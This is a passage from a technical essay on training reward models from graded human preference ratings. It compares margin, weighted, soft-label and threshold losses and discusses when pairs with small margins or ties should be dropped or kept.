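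The margin isn't a target for the gap. If everyone chooses answer A, the gap can grow without limit, as under the standard loss. Suppose instead that 90% choose A, 10% choose B, and a margin of 3 applies whichever side wins. At a gap of g, the average loss is

−0.9 log σ(g − 3) − 0.1 log σ(−g − 3).

This is lowest where the upward push from the choices of A balances the downward push from the choices of B:

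0.9 × σ(3 − g) = 0.1 × σ(3 + g).

When 90% of people choose A, the margin raises the reward gap that minimizes the loss from 2.20 to 5.08. When 55% choose A, it raises the gap from 0.20 to 1.55. The gap no longer equals the log-odds of choosing A, and reading it that way would imply that 99.4% of people prefer A in the first case and 82% in the second.

This stretching happens because the two probabilities in the formula, σ(g − 3) and σ(−g − 3), don't add up to 1. For two equally good answers, each probability is about 5%, which leaves 90% for a third outcome, such as a tie. The formula would suit annotators who declare a tie unless one answer seems much better. Under that assumption, close answers should produce many ties, so data without ties imply that the answers are far apart.

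Some developers use the same margin for every pair. This doesn't ensure a minimum gap between the winning and losing scores when annotators disagree, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a common extension that does. With a margin of 3, the pair that splits 55 to 45 ends up with a gap of only 1.55, and a pair that splits evenly has a gap of 0.

### Weighting the loss

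For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the rating instead:

−m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data. If everyone who judges a pair gives the same rating, the weight multiplies the pushes in both directions equally. The best gap stays at 2.20 for a 90% share, and it still equals the log-odds. The weights therefore make errors on strong preferences more costly without assuming anything about how large the gap should be.

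They do change the optimum when one side feels more strongly than the other. If a share p of people choose A with a weight of w_A, and the rest choose B with a weight of w_B, the best gap is

log [p w_A / ((1 − p) w_B)].

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If a slight preference has a weight of 1 and a strong one has a weight of 3, the gap between A's score and B's is log(0.6/1.2), or −0.69, so B scores higher although most people chose A. In the Pell Grants example, 20% of students value the information ten times as much as it annoys the other 80%. With weights of 1 and 10, including it would score 0.92 higher than leaving it out. If the scale stopped at 3, leaving it out would score 0.29 higher.

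Wang and colleagues average each pair's ratings before training, so their weights can't resolve this kind of disagreement within a pair. The weights only affect how much one pair counts relative to another.

### Soft labels

A third approach replaces the annotator's choice with a probability q that depends on the rating:

−q log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (1 − q) log σ(r_rejected − r_chosen).

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trace this loss to a 2024 report on Apple's language models. They give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values of q for four ratings, from strongest to weakest. If everyone chooses the same answer, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of q, so these values correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

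A soft label of 0.95 amounts to a prediction that 95% of people would agree, so it treats rated strength as a measure of discriminability. If the data already contain several judgments of the pair, the loss counts disagreement twice. When 90% choose A and every label is 0.95, the effective share for A is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, and the reward gap falls to 1.82.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets q to σ(γm), where m is the difference in quality scores and γ is a tuned constant. The best gap is then γm. If γ is 1/3, a 9-point difference gives a soft label of 95% and a gap of 3, while a 3-point difference gives 73% and a gap of 1. This is the same kind of target as in Whitfill and Slocum's regression on prices. It makes the strongest assumption of all these methods, that each point of quality is worth the same amount on every prompt.

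The losses also produce gradients of different sizes during training. The table shows how fast each loss falls as the gap grows for a pair rated "much better".

| Current reward gap | Standard loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

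The weighted loss concentrates on pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. The subtracted margin keeps widening the score gap on pairs already in the right order, while the soft label eventually narrows it. Wang and colleagues worry that the high loss the subtracted margin gives correctly ordered pairs could move a model away from correct predictions. Any such harm would have to come through other pairs, whose scores depend on the same parameters, because the loss always moves the pair's own scores in the right direction.

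### Do margins and weights improve accuracy?

Meta compared its two sets of margins with the standard loss on helpfulness pairs. The table shows how often each reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (up to 1) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
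| Large (up to 3) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most where annotators saw the largest differences, but the average gain was only about half a point. The large margins also pushed many reward scores toward the top or bottom of the range, leaving fewer in between. The formula predicts that scores will spread out to some extent. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and suggested more work on calibrating rewards.

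The pairs that benefited most also became rarer as Meta's chatbot improved. Over 14 weekly batches of data, annotators rated fewer pairs "significantly better" and more "negligibly better". Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin's benefit had diminished as the data grew, but gives no figures. One possible reason is that a reward model with enough data can learn which differences are large by pooling choices across similar pairs, so the ratings add less.

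Wang and colleagues had much less data, with 6,766 training pairs, but a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which a reward model should score the better answer higher.

| Starting model | Standard loss | Subtracted margin | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1 after training to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

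The weighted loss scored highest from both starting points, about a point above the standard loss. The standard error of these scores is roughly half a point, though testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Wang and colleagues also tried several learning rates and saved versions of each model, then reported the version that scored best on RewardBench itself, so the reported scores partly reflect luck. When they trained from the original Llama 3.1, the weighted loss improved the scores for safety and difficult chat questions but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 96.0.

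They suggest that weights may also protect against labeling errors, because annotators make more errors on slight preferences, which get less weight. This would be a good reason to use weights even if the ratings don't measure value precisely. However, weighting could also make a reward model less sensitive to small differences that annotators judge correctly.

Margins that don't come from ratings seem to help less. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared the standard loss with seven alternatives on a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. The standard loss had the highest average on RewardBench, 93.8, while the others ranged from 87.6 to 93.7. One alternative was the hinge loss,

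max(0, m − (r_chosen − r_rejected)),

where m is the same for every pair. Its minimum for a single pair is at m whenever more than half of people, but not all, choose A. A 55% share and a 90% share therefore lead to the same gap, so the loss discards what the frequencies show about size. Another alternative used the squared difference between the gap and m. Its best gap is (2p − 1)m, which is 0.1m at 55% and 0.8m at 90%. The two losses scored 93.3 and 92.3.

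Differences this small are hard to interpret. Another of the alternatives divided the reward gap by a constant before applying the standard formula. This changes the unit of the rewards, so the best-fitting rewards put answers in the same order. Yet the result was 93.7 instead of 93.8 overall, and 94.3 instead of 95.8 on ordinary chat questions. Changing the unit can affect training, but the example shows that results in one category can vary by a point or more without any new assumption about preferences.

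### Learning where each rating begins

Margins, weights and soft labels require someone to decide in advance how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues learn this from the data instead. They apply the threshold model of graded ratings to the reward gap and estimate the thresholds between ratings along with the reward scores.

On a scale with three strengths and a tie, there are three thresholds on each side of zero. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for B mirror those for A. Call them t₁, t₂ and t₃, in ascending order. Then

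P(A at least slightly better) = σ(gap − t₁)

P(A at least better) = σ(gap − t₂)

P(A much better) = σ(gap − t₃).

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 2.25. Subtracting one probability from the next gives a 32% chance of "much better", 36% of "better", 17% of "slightly better" and 9% of a tie. The remaining 6% of ratings favor B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual rating.

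If everyone rates A "better", the best-fitting gap is 2.25, halfway between the second and third thresholds. If everyone says "slightly better", it is 1. Only unanimous "much better" ratings push the gap up without limit, because that range has no upper end. For those ratings, the loss is −log σ(gap − t₃), which is Meta's formula with the top threshold as the margin. The two losses differ for weaker ratings such as "slightly better", which Meta's formula treats only as a lower bound on the gap, while the threshold model also gives it an upper bound.

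The thresholds need a further constraint, because training can otherwise lower the loss just by enlarging the scores and thresholds together. If a pair has a score gap of 1.5 and its rating covers gaps from 1 to 2, the probability of that rating is 24%. If all scores and thresholds are ten times as large, the gap is 15, the range is 10 to 20, and the probability is 99%. The scores keep the same proportions, but the noise is now negligible compared with them. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls within its correct range, enlarging the scale always lowers the loss further, so no finite solution is best. They add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds in their experiments kept growing throughout training.

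The size of this penalty therefore helps set the unit of the reward scores. Developers who use the scores for reinforcement learning have to account for this, because a larger unit has the same effect as a weaker penalty for moving away from the original language model.

### How well the threshold model works

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 separately. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench, giving twelve settings. The table shows each method's average over the six scores on each benchmark and the number of settings in which it did best.

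| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Weighted loss | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Thresholds, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Thresholds, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold loss | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

The symmetric version has the best average on both benchmarks, but older methods won four settings, three of them with Mistral as the base model. The all-threshold loss sums a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. The printed formula assigns ties and slight preferences for the first answer to the same range, which would blur the distinction between them if the code does the same.

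Asymmetric thresholds did worse in ten of the twelve settings, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. A simpler explanation is that the order of the two answers is arbitrary. "A is much better" and "B is much worse" are the same rating, so apart from position effects, separate thresholds for the two sides can only fit noise.

These tables don't include the standard loss, so they don't show whether using the ratings is better than ignoring them. Each result also comes from a single training run, and a test with altered labels suggests how much the scores may vary. When the researchers moved every rating in HelpSteer2 up or down by one level at random, the RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original ratings. With half of the ratings moved, it was 82.9%. The score more likely stayed stable because it depends mainly on which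 answer was rated better, which the changes never reversed, and very little on distinctions between neighboring ratings. The researchers attribute the stability to the thresholds, which can absorb systematic errors by annotators, but these errors weren't systematic, because half of them went up and half down.

A more direct test is whether the model can predict the rating itself. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time, compared with 60% on its training data, and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Always predicting a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, because 22% of the averaged ratings in the full dataset are ties and another 33% are slight preferences. The model has therefore learned something about preference strength, but its predictions are far from precise.

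The paper also reports accuracies of about 55% and 85% for the same two measures. Its introduction and main results don't make clear that these figures come from validation pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset more than four times as large.

The researchers also trained models with the older losses and fitted thresholds afterwards, to check whether the thresholds have to be part of training. The best of these models came within one level on only 49% of the test pairs, which is worse than always predicting a tie. The comparison may be unfair, because they fitted the thresholds to gaps on the training data, where an overfitted model's gaps are larger than on new pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate data would be a better test.

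Their only comparison with the standard loss concerns errors on RewardBench. The standard model put 433 pairs in the wrong order and the threshold model 282. When the models were wrong, the average score gap in the wrong direction was 3.83 for the standard model and 0.50 for the threshold model, which the researchers describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. The number of errors is meaningful, but the severity depends on the scale of each model's scores. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the threshold model's scores small, while nothing limits the standard model's. Dividing all the standard model's scores by eight would reduce its average error to 0.48 without changing any ranking. To show that the threshold model is less confident when it is wrong, the researchers would have to compare its errors with its typical gap.

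### Margins in direct preference optimization

In DPO, where the language model's own probabilities supply the scores, the reward gap is

τ × [log (π(A)/π₀(A)) − log (π(B)/π₀(B))],

where π and π₀ are an answer's probabilities under the model in training and the original model, and τ is the penalty strength. Developers can put this gap into any of the losses above. Afsharrad and colleagues write out a threshold version but leave testing it to future work. Lambert lists other methods that use the size of a difference in reward, including one that adds a reward model's scores to a DPO-style loss and another, REBEL, that uses regression.

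Since the gap is part of the language model, stretching it changes the model's behavior directly. With τ set to 1, the standard loss should make an answer that 55% of people prefer 1.2 times as likely relative to its rival, while a margin of 3 should make it 4.7 times as likely. For an answer that 90% prefer, the margin raises the factor from 9 to 161.

Margin-based losses may have little effect in practice. Wang and colleagues trained models with three versions of DPO on HelpSteer2-Preference. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the standard version scored 52.8%, the version with a margin 52.6% and the weighted version 52.9%, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. The results on two other benchmarks were similarly close.

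Kim and colleagues found larger differences with soft labels. They trained Google's Gemma models and had GPT-4 rate the models' answers from 1 to 10 on the MT-bench benchmark. When trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had also supplied the quality scores, the larger model scored 7.40 with ordinary DPO and only slightly higher, 7.53, with soft labels. When trained on Reddit data, with net votes as the measure of quality, it scored 6.49 with ordinary DPO and 7.23 with soft labels. The model had scored 6.84 before either kind of training, so ordinary DPO on the Reddit data made it worse.

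Some of this benefit could come simply from softening the labels, since any label below 100% stops the gap from growing without limit. But limiting the gap doesn't guarantee a good result. Identity preference optimization, which pulls every gap toward one fixed size, scored only 6.50 on UltraFeedback.

### Finding margins without ratings

A reward model can also supply its own margins. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin during training according to the model's confidence and reports better accuracy than without this adjustment. This method requires no ratings, but it adds no outside information about preference strength. If the model is already confident in preferences based on spelling, the margin will increase that confidence.

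Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. Someone who prefers A to B on one prompt and C to D on another would say whether A beats B by more than C beats D. In their loss, the gap of the weaker preference serves as the margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(gap_stronger − gap_weaker).

If the first gap is currently 2 and the second is 1.5, the loss is 0.47, and widening the first gap lowers it. Narrowing the second gap would also lower the loss, but could eventually reverse the weaker preference, so the method treats the second gap as a fixed number at each step. It also caps that gap to keep training stable.

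This question resembles the choice between exchanging a toaster and exchanging a waxer, which Baccelli and Mongin accept as evidence of preference strength. It doesn't require people to share an understanding of "much better". Because the two preferences can come from different prompts, it could also provide the common unit that comparisons within prompts lack. However, each answer shows only which difference is larger, and these experiments don't show that people can answer reliably, because all the labels came from AI. Chittepu and colleagues derived the labels in the main experiment from the AI-written scores in UltraFeedback, and in a smaller experiment they asked GPT-4.1.

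They compared two ways of choosing which preferences to pair. One makes every preference the stronger member of a pair equally often. The other pairs them at random, so strong preferences are the stronger member more often and have more influence. The table shows win rates against ordinary DPO for a model with 3 billion parameters, as judged by another reward model.

| Training method | Picks the preferred answer | Win rate |
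|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | n/a |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss weighted by scores | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Comparing preferences, equal turns | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Comparing preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The 80% accuracy is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because it rose slightly when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones. They conclude that the accuracy may come from how they selected the pairs rather than from information about strength. Random pairing gave the best win rate, but its lead over margins from scores is within the uncertainty of about a point on each figure.

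With labels from GPT-4.1 and only 5,000 preferences, the lead was larger, 62.2% against 56.9%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback scores on 75% of the pairs where it gave a stronger preference. In both experiments, the method that produced the best answers was not the most accurate at picking the preferred one, so a benchmark like RewardBench may miss some of the benefit of information about preference strength.

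### Which loss fits which rating?

In both the misspelled-word and dangerous-health-advice examples, 99 of 100 annotators choose the better answer. Suppose all 100, including the one who disagrees, rate the first difference "slightly better" and the second "much better". The table shows the best reward gap under each loss, using margins of 1 and 3, soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95, and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

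| Loss | One misspelled word | Dangerous health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Weighted | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Subtracted margin | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Soft labels | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Thresholds | 1.0 | 7.6 |

The subtracted margin separates the two pairs, but it also widens the gap for the misspelled word, which was already far too large. No obvious meaning of "slightly better" would justify this. Subtracting a margin makes more sense for the top rating alone, where it agrees with the threshold model.

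Soft labels suit ratings that express confidence. If "much better" means "I expect nearly everyone to agree", then 0.95 is a reasonable label, and a developer can check it by asking more people. For the misspelled word, annotators who understood the scale this way should choose the top rating, since nearly everyone agrees. The guidelines for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 instead define the ratings by how serious the difference is, so soft labels don't suit those ratings.

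Weighting the loss by a rating is appropriate when the rating describes how serious a mistake on that pair would be. If a reward model can't get every pair right, the weights reduce errors on the pairs where mistakes matter most. The reward gap is still an estimate of how often people choose one response over the other, so a developer who needs value differences for trade-offs between prompts won't get them from a weighted loss alone.

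Thresholds are the best match for ratings that describe the size of a difference in ordered categories, because they don't assume that "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better". Margin matching and regression make sense only when the numbers have a meaning, as prices do. But thresholds require annotators to draw the lines in the same places on every prompt, and NVIDIA's two contractors apparently didn't. A developer could allow for that by fitting separate thresholds for each group, provided that both groups had rated some of the same pairs.

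## Should pairs with small margins be dropped or kept?

A developer can drop the pairs that annotators barely distinguished instead of changing the loss. Meta did this for Llama 3. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's annotators used four ratings, but the developers merged the top two and discarded every pair with a lower rating. Dropping these pairs may remove noise or information, depending on why their margins are small.

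### The case against close pairs

If 52% of people prefer answer A, a single judgment favors answer B almost half the time. Such labels can be harmless, because across many similar pairs they balance out and leave a reward gap near zero. But a large network that sees only one label per pair can memorize it and learn a large reward gap in favor of whichever answer happened to be chosen.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset twelve times each, and scored the same pairs with a reward model. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest.

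They also give a mathematical argument for preferring large gaps. Suppose a share p of people would choose answer A, and the dataset's only label for the pair names A. The standard loss counts only that label, whereas a loss based on everyone's choices would give the two answers weights of p and 1 − p. The two losses differ by (1 − p) × gap. Lin and colleagues square this difference, average it over all pairs and write the result as

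[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average gap².

The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend pairs with large, consistent gaps. But the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two parts are uncorrelated, and here the gap determines p. For a single pair, the squared difference is 0 at a gap of 0, peaks at 0.08 at a gap of about 1.3, and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 3. By this measure, pairs on which people split 78 to 22 are the worst, and exact ties do no harm. The argument also assumes that the label names the more popular answer, so it leaves out the wrong labels that make close pairs suspect.

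Their experiments are better evidence. They trained a first reward model on all the data, ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the rewards it gave the two answers, kept the top share and trained a second reward model on those pairs. They then used each reward model for reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the dataset's preferred answers on 512 prompts. The table shows the best win rate for each kind of subset.

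| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Selection beat random subsets by 6 to 9 points. It also helped with DPO, where the win rate for Llama 2 rose from 66.8% with all pairs to 73.6% with the top 60%. The standard error of each figure is about 2 points, and training runs probably vary too, since a random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points for Mistral. But the advantage of selection appeared for all three models and at nearly every share of pairs tested.

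The selected pairs did not make the reward models noticeably better at picking the answer people preferred. Lin and colleagues report an improvement in "calibrated accuracy", the average probability a reward model assigns to the preferred answer, but this figure can rise just because the gap between the two answers' rewards widens. A model that is right on 70% of pairs scores 55% if all its gaps are 0.5 and 68% if they are all 3. Wider gaps also act like a weaker penalty in reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the improvement in win rates.

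A theorem in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also gives a stronger guarantee when preferences are clearer. It bounds regret, the average value lost by giving the answer with the highest estimated score instead of the best one. If ε is the squared error of the estimated scores, regret is at most a constant times ε^(1/3). The exponent improves to 1/(3 − 2α) if close contests are rare, meaning that the share of prompts on which the best answer beats a given rival with a probability of 50% + t or less is at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)). A higher α means clearer preferences. To halve the bound, ε must fall to an eighth of its value without this condition, to a quarter when α is 0.5, and to about half when α is close to 1.

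However, the condition describes the prompts on which the model will have to choose. Removing close pairs from the training data doesn't make users' questions clearer, so the theorem doesn't show that removing them helps.

### Weak labels and contradicted labels

Some pairs that look weak are pairs where the model disagrees with the label, rather than near-ties. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on overly difficult pairs, identified by their high loss on held-out data, lowered win rates by 9.4%. The standard loss is 0.69 when the model scores both answers equally, and higher when it scores the rejected answer above the chosen one.

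In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. The strength was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the rejected answer scored higher on average. It was almost exactly zero for two replies to someone who wanted a running routine, "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" For a pair in which the chosen answer refused to give out a singer's home address, it was 9.16.

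GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strength, 54% of those near zero, and 96% of the 500 with the highest. The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The others did much better, but the model trained on the top tenth was not the best. Its training loss quickly fell to zero, apparently because it had learned superficial patterns.

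When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became useful training data. This doesn't prove the original labels were mistakes, because they had been selected for contradicting the majority pattern. Flipping them would restore that pattern even if they were the sincere views of a minority.

Soft labels helped with the strongest pairs because they kept the loss from reaching zero. When training on the full dataset, the researchers also softened the labels of pairs with negative strength. Both flipping and softening labels made reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbots much better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on ordinary ones, though some of the improvement could come from the margin that most versions also added to the loss. The uncorrected reward model did better on the original human labels. The researchers attribute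 this to overfitting to noise, but that conclusion depends on trusting GPT-4 over the annotators.

### What a tie teaches

Even when clear pairs are labeled perfectly, a model trained on them can learn to reward features other than quality. If the better answer in the training data is usually longer, length and quality both predict the label, and the model learns to reward both. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified form of DPO with small reward gaps in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem, because it contains the same correlation.

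A tie can remove it. Take two answers that are equally good but differ in length, and pick the "winner" at random. If the model puts the longer one ahead by m, the average of the two possible losses is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be labelled the better one, the expected logistic loss is lowest when m, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, is 0. The gradient pulling m towards zero has a size of 0.23 when m is 1 and 0.45 when m is 3. Random labels on close pairs therefore teach the model that length shouldn't count, even though they make those pairs look worthless.

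In the simplest case, if a share q of the training pairs are ordinary and length varies v times as much within the ties (measured by variance), the weight on length falls to at most

q / (q + (1 − q)v)

of its former value. With 30% ties, that is 70% when v is 1 and 32% when v is 5. The best ties are therefore close in value but very different in whatever should not matter. They needn't be exact.

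Moya and colleagues tested this by training a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but features such as lobby size and number of employees correlated with quality in the training data.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Correlations suppressed | 74% | 83% |
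| Correlations reversed | 64% | 87% |

The researchers could easily construct good ties because they knew which features were irrelevant. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, a reader pointed out that this judgment may be flawed, and the person who replied agreed. If careful raters share some of the biases of hasty ones, ties will remove only the biases that the careful raters avoid.

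The model also learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both answers the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore choose the ties on which the model's reward gap is largest. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, and 500 random ones gave 74.6%. In a second task, where the safer answer usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. The most useful ties thus have a small value difference but a large reward gap, so it matters which margin a developer means by "small".

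### Ties from annotators

When annotators can declare a tie, a reward model can learn from it directly. Liu, Pan and colleagues give a tie a label of 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss. They assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If 80% prefer it, for example, the labels could be 60% wins and 40% ties. Their variance would then be 0.06, compared with 0.16 if ties weren't allowed. For an evenly split pair, the variance would fall from 0.25 to zero if every label were a tie.

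They prove that, under this assumption, finer labels never increase and can reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. In their experiments, the reward models improved when ties replaced some of the clear pairs and the total number of pairs stayed the same. But they generated the labels from a large reward model's probabilities, in a way that satisfied the assumption. Real annotators might call every close pair a tie. The labels for a pair in which 60% of people prefer one response would then average 0.5, and the reward model would miss a real preference.

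Researchers who train reward models for images and video have other reasons to keep ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that a standard Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos sizeable reward gaps, while a loss with a separate probability for ties brings those gaps close to zero. In the usual form of that loss, the paper's setting gives two equally good videos a two-thirds probability of tying. *SoliReward* (2025) argues that training only on wins and losses keeps widening the reward gaps and creates isolated peaks in the reward, which a video generator can exploit without making better videos.

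Two edited images may also tie overall because one follows the instructions better and the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025) turns such a tie into two training examples with opposite labels. For a single overall score, this has the same effect as counting the tie twice, so knowing which image is better on which quality can help only if the model represents the two qualities separately.

Keeping ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles, using comparisons between possible predictions. Labeling tied predictions 0.5 instead of leaving them out changed the results slightly and inconsistently, mostly within the margin of error. Those ties were predictions with equal errors, and nobody had chosen them to correct a particular bias.

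### When the selecting model is wrong

A developer who selects pairs by reward gap relies on the model that computes it. Suppose this model overrates length, and 100 pairs each contain a long answer and an equally good short one. Annotators picked the long answer in 50 pairs and the short one in the other 50, but the model scores the long answer 2 points higher every time. Lin and colleagues' rule ignores the direction of the gap, so it would treat all 100 pairs alike. If it kept them, training on their labels would shrink the long answers' lead towards zero. A rule that keeps only pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer well ahead would drop every vote for a short answer. Flipping the labels that contradict the model would turn those votes into votes for length. Under either of these last two rules, the next reward model would overrate length even more.

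Even when selection ignores the direction, the first model may miss a subtle factual error and give the wrong answer and the right one nearly the same score. Selection will then discard a pair that could have taught the model the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a model may learn about format or when to refuse but not about subtle truthfulness.

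Using a second model helps catch a mislabeled pair only if that model clearly favors the other answer. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* gives an example in which a wrong answer was labeled as preferred. A reward model put the wrong answer ahead by 6.2, while the language model's implicit scores put the correct one ahead by 5.5. A rule meant to select pairs the language model has yet to learn would subtract −5.5 from 6.2 and get 11.7, nearly seven times the average under that rule. The paper instead ignores which answer each model favors and subtracts 5.5 from 6.2. This gives 0.7, below its average of 1.3, so the pair would probably be dropped. But if the language model had been undecided, the score would have been about 6.2, and the mislabeled pair would have been kept.

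*Less is More* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between the explicit and implicit gaps, and gives a pair low priority if either gap is small. It would therefore give low priority to a pair with a large explicit gap and a small implicit one, the kind of pair that the absolute-gap rule ranks highest.

Dropping close pairs can also remove whole subjects from the training data. If people split almost evenly on answers about politics but agree about recipes, a reward model trained without the close pairs has to score political answers using what it learned from recipes. Flipping minority labels distorts the data more, because it makes a 60–40 split look unanimous.

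### Asking questions that people can answer

A developer who is still collecting data can choose better pairs. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a four-legged robot. Five people each judged the same 105 pairs of videos of simulated walking. For each pair, they chose the video that was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt, or answered "Can't decide".

When the two options in a pair differed least in how closely they matched the reference, participants said about 60% of the time that they couldn't decide. They could always decide when the difference exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference. If the undecided participants had been forced to choose and had guessed, accuracy on the most similar pairs could have fallen to about 62%. Letting participants say they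 couldn't decide therefore kept many random labels out of the data.

DAPPER uses the "Can't decide" answers to train a second model that predicts whether people can tell two ways of walking apart. It gives priority to pairs that this model rates as easy to judge. It also trains each new way of walking from scratch, with a reward for being distinguishable from earlier ones, so that there are easier pairs to show. In tests with a simulated judge that needed large differences to make a choice, a version without that reward required more than three times as many comparisons as the full method, and the standard method failed to learn the target within 2,000 comparisons.

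The robot still learned to match the target closely, because it could learn about two similar ways of walking by comparing each with a third that was easier to tell apart from them. This approach is harder to apply to chatbot answers, since the pairs that are easiest to tell apart may differ only in spelling. A developer would have to look for pairs that are easy to judge on the qualities that matter.

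### Which pairs to drop

The right policy depends on what made the margin small and on what the reward model has already learned.

| Situation | Policy |
|---|---|
| Annotators couldn't judge the answers | Drop the pair, or ask again with more time or information |
| The answers are equally good and already have similar scores | Drop the pair if training is expensive |
| The answers are equally good but have very different scores | Keep the pair as a tie |
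| People have firm, opposing preferences | Keep the labels from both sides |
| People see a difference that the reward model misses | Keep the label and collect similar pairs |

Dropping close pairs is most attractive when the labels are noisy, the dataset is large and the remaining pairs cover the same subjects. Ties are more useful when developers expect a misleading correlation, such as the one between length and quality, to change after training. A reward gap alone doesn't show which of these cases applies. Before discarding pairs with small gaps, a developer could ask several people about a random sample of them. If they mostly agree, the reward model is missing a difference that people can see. If they split, asking the same people again would help show whether they are guessing or have stable, differing preferences.

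## How finely can a model be aligned with preferences measured this way?

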